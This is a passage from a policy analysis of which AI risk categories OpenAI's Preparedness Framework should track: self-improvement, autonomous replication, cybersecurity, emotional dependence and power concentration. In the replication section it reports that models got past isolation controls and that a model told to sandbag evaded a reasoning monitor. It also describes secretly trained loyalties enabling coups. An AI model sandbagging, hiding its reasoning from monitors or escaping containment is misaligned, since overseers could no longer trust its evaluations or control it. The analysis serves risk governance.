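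There are still good reasons to treat the two differently. No experiment has found a model that can talk people out of correcting it, whereas OpenAI can compare a model's research work with that of its own staff. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It can reach the Critical threshold by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in 4 weeks instead of 20, and sustaining that pace for several months.

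One of OpenAI's tests uses 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them in September 2026, but OpenAI still rated it below High. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High two months later. These tests are limited evidence of the hazard, because they come mostly from the company itself and measure research skill rather than harm. The pathway from faster research to a catastrophe is also graded limited, because it is credible but undemonstrated. These two grades make the hazard "possible", the same grade as manipulation.

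A possible hazard would normally go in the lower tier, but self-improvement deserves a full listing because it could leave less time to deal with every other danger and because a usable test exists. Listing it also adds only a modest burden at first, since OpenAI's specific requirement for this category at the High threshold is tighter security.

### Autonomous replication

OpenAI held back autonomous replication because the threat model was not mature enough. Under the five criteria, this is a doubt about plausibility. It also affects measurability, because nobody can design a good test without knowing which steps matter. Persuasion had a similar weakness, since nobody had demonstrated the steps between a convincing conversation and a severe harm. But OpenAI did not give persuasion the research programme or likely route to promotion that it gave autonomous replication.

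OpenAI's definition of the replication category excludes harm that depends on a Tracked Category, which makes the threat model harder to complete. A replicating model would probably get more servers by hacking into them, and OpenAI would count that danger under cybersecurity. The replication category would then cover only models that pay for their servers, perhaps through fraud, which is a narrower and less likely threat. OpenAI should drop this exclusion and assess replication together with hacking.

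The evidence has also changed since 2025. During tests in 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them. Sandbagging, another Research Category, has become a practical problem too. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor reading its reasoning, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose. The monitor had caught nearly all of the previous model's deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly decided to underperform. A low score on a test of self-copying is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was a year earlier.

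Autonomous replication is also a "possible" hazard, and like self-improvement it could defeat the response, because nobody could be sure of finding every copy. However, it has no settled test. The governance framework has tiers for loss of control, and the highest includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", but OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory. The entry belongs in the list's lower tier, with a public deadline for developing a test. It should move up as soon as the test works, for the same reasons that self-improvement was admitted.

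### Cybersecurity

OpenAI listed cybersecurity as a risk category long before its models were capable of dangerous hacking. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o Low for cybersecurity, one level below the model's rating for persuasion. Test results that showed little danger are one of the better arguments for having dropped persuasion, but OpenAI never treated such results as a reason to stop testing for cybersecurity.

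The regular tests then gave useful warning. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to find hidden text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though every new model might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model had reached it.

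Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, partly from memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. So OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor on these, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

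The most realistic evidence comes from two attacks on widely used software. Experts supervised them for safety but were not allowed to give Astra any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections, although the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual defences. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

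Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but it did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and two successes are a small sample. OpenAI was still right to apply the stricter safeguards, because otherwise it would have continued developing the model with weaker ones while collecting more examples.

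Two teams using different tests both found that Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws in real software. This counts as sufficient evidence from evaluations, and real attacks add at least limited evidence. Together they make the hazard "probable", a higher grade than manipulation gets.

#### Are more ordinary attacks "net new"?

Most of the harm so far comes from familiar attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI in November 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly says AI is changing the speed, scale and economics of cybersecurity,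 while many underlying weaknesses, such as insecure software and poor access controls, are decades old.

An increase in break-ins can still count as "net new", because OpenAI's wording allows for changes in scale and cost. But if a change in scale or cost is enough to meet the test for cybersecurity, it should also be enough for persuasion, since a model can hold millions of conversations at once.

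Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with the previous model, assuming the same price per unit of text. That falls short of the tenfold saving proposed earlier as a test of novelty. If the next two generations each brought the same saving, the cost would fall to a twenty-seventh of the level before Astra, but no model would pass the test when compared with its predecessor. A fixed baseline, such as 2021, would show the combined saving.

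#### Are they "irremediable"?

Victims can usually recover from an ordinary cyberattack by restoring their files and repairing the flaw. If AI caused 100,000 extra break-ins a year at an average cost of $100,000, the damage would be $10 billion, which is serious but far below OpenAI's severity bar. Each victim would feel the harm immediately, so the attacks might meet the fifth criterion as "instantaneous", but only if a year of separate losses counts as one outcome.

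Cybersecurity therefore qualifies for the top tier because of its worst cases. OpenAI plans for three: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". Even the last may fall short of the $200 billion assumed earlier as OpenAI's bar, since a multibillion-dollar loss could be $5 billion, a fortieth of that amount.

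OpenAI is right not to apply the bar too literally, since nobody can accurately predict what such an attack would cost. But it justified dropping persuasion by discussing political campaigning and influence operations, which are closer to the everyday harms of persuasion than to the worst ones. A consistent assessment would compare the worst plausible cases in both categories. Cybersecurity would still have the stronger case for inclusion, because there is much better evidence for its worst cases.

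### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Some people rely on a chatbot for comfort so heavily that they neglect other relationships or become distressed without it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, and the evidence of harm is still weak. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people. Those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. Families have also sued chatbot companies after suicides, but a lawsuit doesn't establish that the deaths wouldn't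 have happened without the chatbot. The hazard counts as "possible" because the trial and the reported cases each provide limited evidence at best.

The size of the harm is even less certain. If attachment raised those 1.2 million people's yearly risk of death by one in 10,000, it would cause 120 deaths a year. That would exceed the 50 deaths in the governance framework only if the company added up separate cases over a year. It would still be far below the thousands that the Preparedness Framework requires. Nobody has measured the real figure, which could be zero.

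Emotional dependence also fits poorly on a list of frontier capabilities. People formed attachments to much simpler chatbots, and a product's memory, voice and personality may matter more than how capable the model is. A capability threshold could miss a small model with a very affectionate manner.

The argument that the risk is handled elsewhere is stronger here than it was for persuasion, because OpenAI does test for this one before release. OpenAI trains its models not to encourage dependency in users of any age. It measures how they respond to difficult conversations with under-18s in six areas, including emotional reliance, and Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. But these tests cover only what the model writes, so they can't show whether anyone becomes dependent. OpenAI also compares the scores with an earlier model's, not with a fixed pass mark.

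Under these rules, emotional dependence would go in the lower tier. Moving it higher would require a trial lasting several months in which researchers limit chatbot use for a randomly chosen group, then compare that group's mental health with that of the other participants. Companies could also give independent researchers data on their heaviest users, with those users' consent. If such studies found serious harm in even a small share of users, the total harm each year could be large enough to justify stronger duties.

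### Concentration of power

The other candidate is the danger that a small group uses AI to gain power that nobody else can check. OpenAI has no entry for it on either of its lists, although its leaders discuss it in public. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) raised the possibility of a future in which a small group holds power. OpenAI has also argued that no small set of actors should be able to dominate the rest. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and credited commercial competition with helping to prevent concentrated power.

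*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more specific pathway. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that did their work could remove this obstacle. The danger would be greatest if the systems were loyal to one leader, if someone had secretly trained a loyalty into them, or if one group had exclusive access to the most capable models.

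An AI-enabled seizure of power would easily meet the criteria for severity and irremediability, since the people who had seized power would control the courts, police and elections that might otherwise undo the harm. It would also be new if AI could replace the cooperation of thousands of people. But the evidence is weak, because nobody has documented a case or run a relevant study, and no test measures how close a model is to making such a takeover possible. The pathway is credible but undemonstrated, so it receives only one limited grade, which leaves the hazard "unresolved".

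Limiting access to a model that can run a government department could increase risk by concentrating power, whereas limiting access to one that can design pathogens reduces risk. Safeguards for one category can therefore make another worse. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, which was a sensible precaution against misuse. A company that did this with every powerful capability, while its own staff had full access, would be concentrating power even if its reason was safety.

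A company is badly placed to assess this risk, because its own leaders are among the people who might gain the power. An outside panel should do it, starting with the six-month provisional listing proposed earlier. During that time, one team could train a secret loyalty into a model and a second team could try to find it. The panel could also examine who inside the company can use unreleased models without monitoring. If the second team often missed the planted loyalties, hidden loyalty would belong permanently in the lower tier, with reliable detection as the goal. Company boards and regulators should deal with exclusive access through rules on who may use the most capable systems, because it isn't a property of a model.

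### The categories compared

In the table, "full" means a listing with thresholds and regular tests, and "lower" means a Research Category or its equivalent. The evidence grades are for severe harm.

| Category | Evidence | Severe | Net new | Hard to repair in time | Usable test | OpenAI's tier | Tier under these rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Probable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rough | Full | Full |
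| Cybersecurity | Probable | Worst cases | Yes, in scale and cost | Worst cases | Yes | Full | Full |
| Self-improvement | Possible | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full | Full |
| Autonomous replication | Possible | Worst cases | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Lower | Lower, then full once a test works |
| Nuclear weapons | Unresolved in public | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Only in secret | Lower | Lower |
| Harmful manipulation | Possible | At a lower bar | For popular assistants | Sometimes | Yes, with volunteers | None | Lower |
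| Emotional dependence | Possible | Unknown | Partly | Sometimes | Partial | None | Lower |
| Concentration of power | Unresolved | Yes | Probably | Yes | Not yet | None | Provisional |
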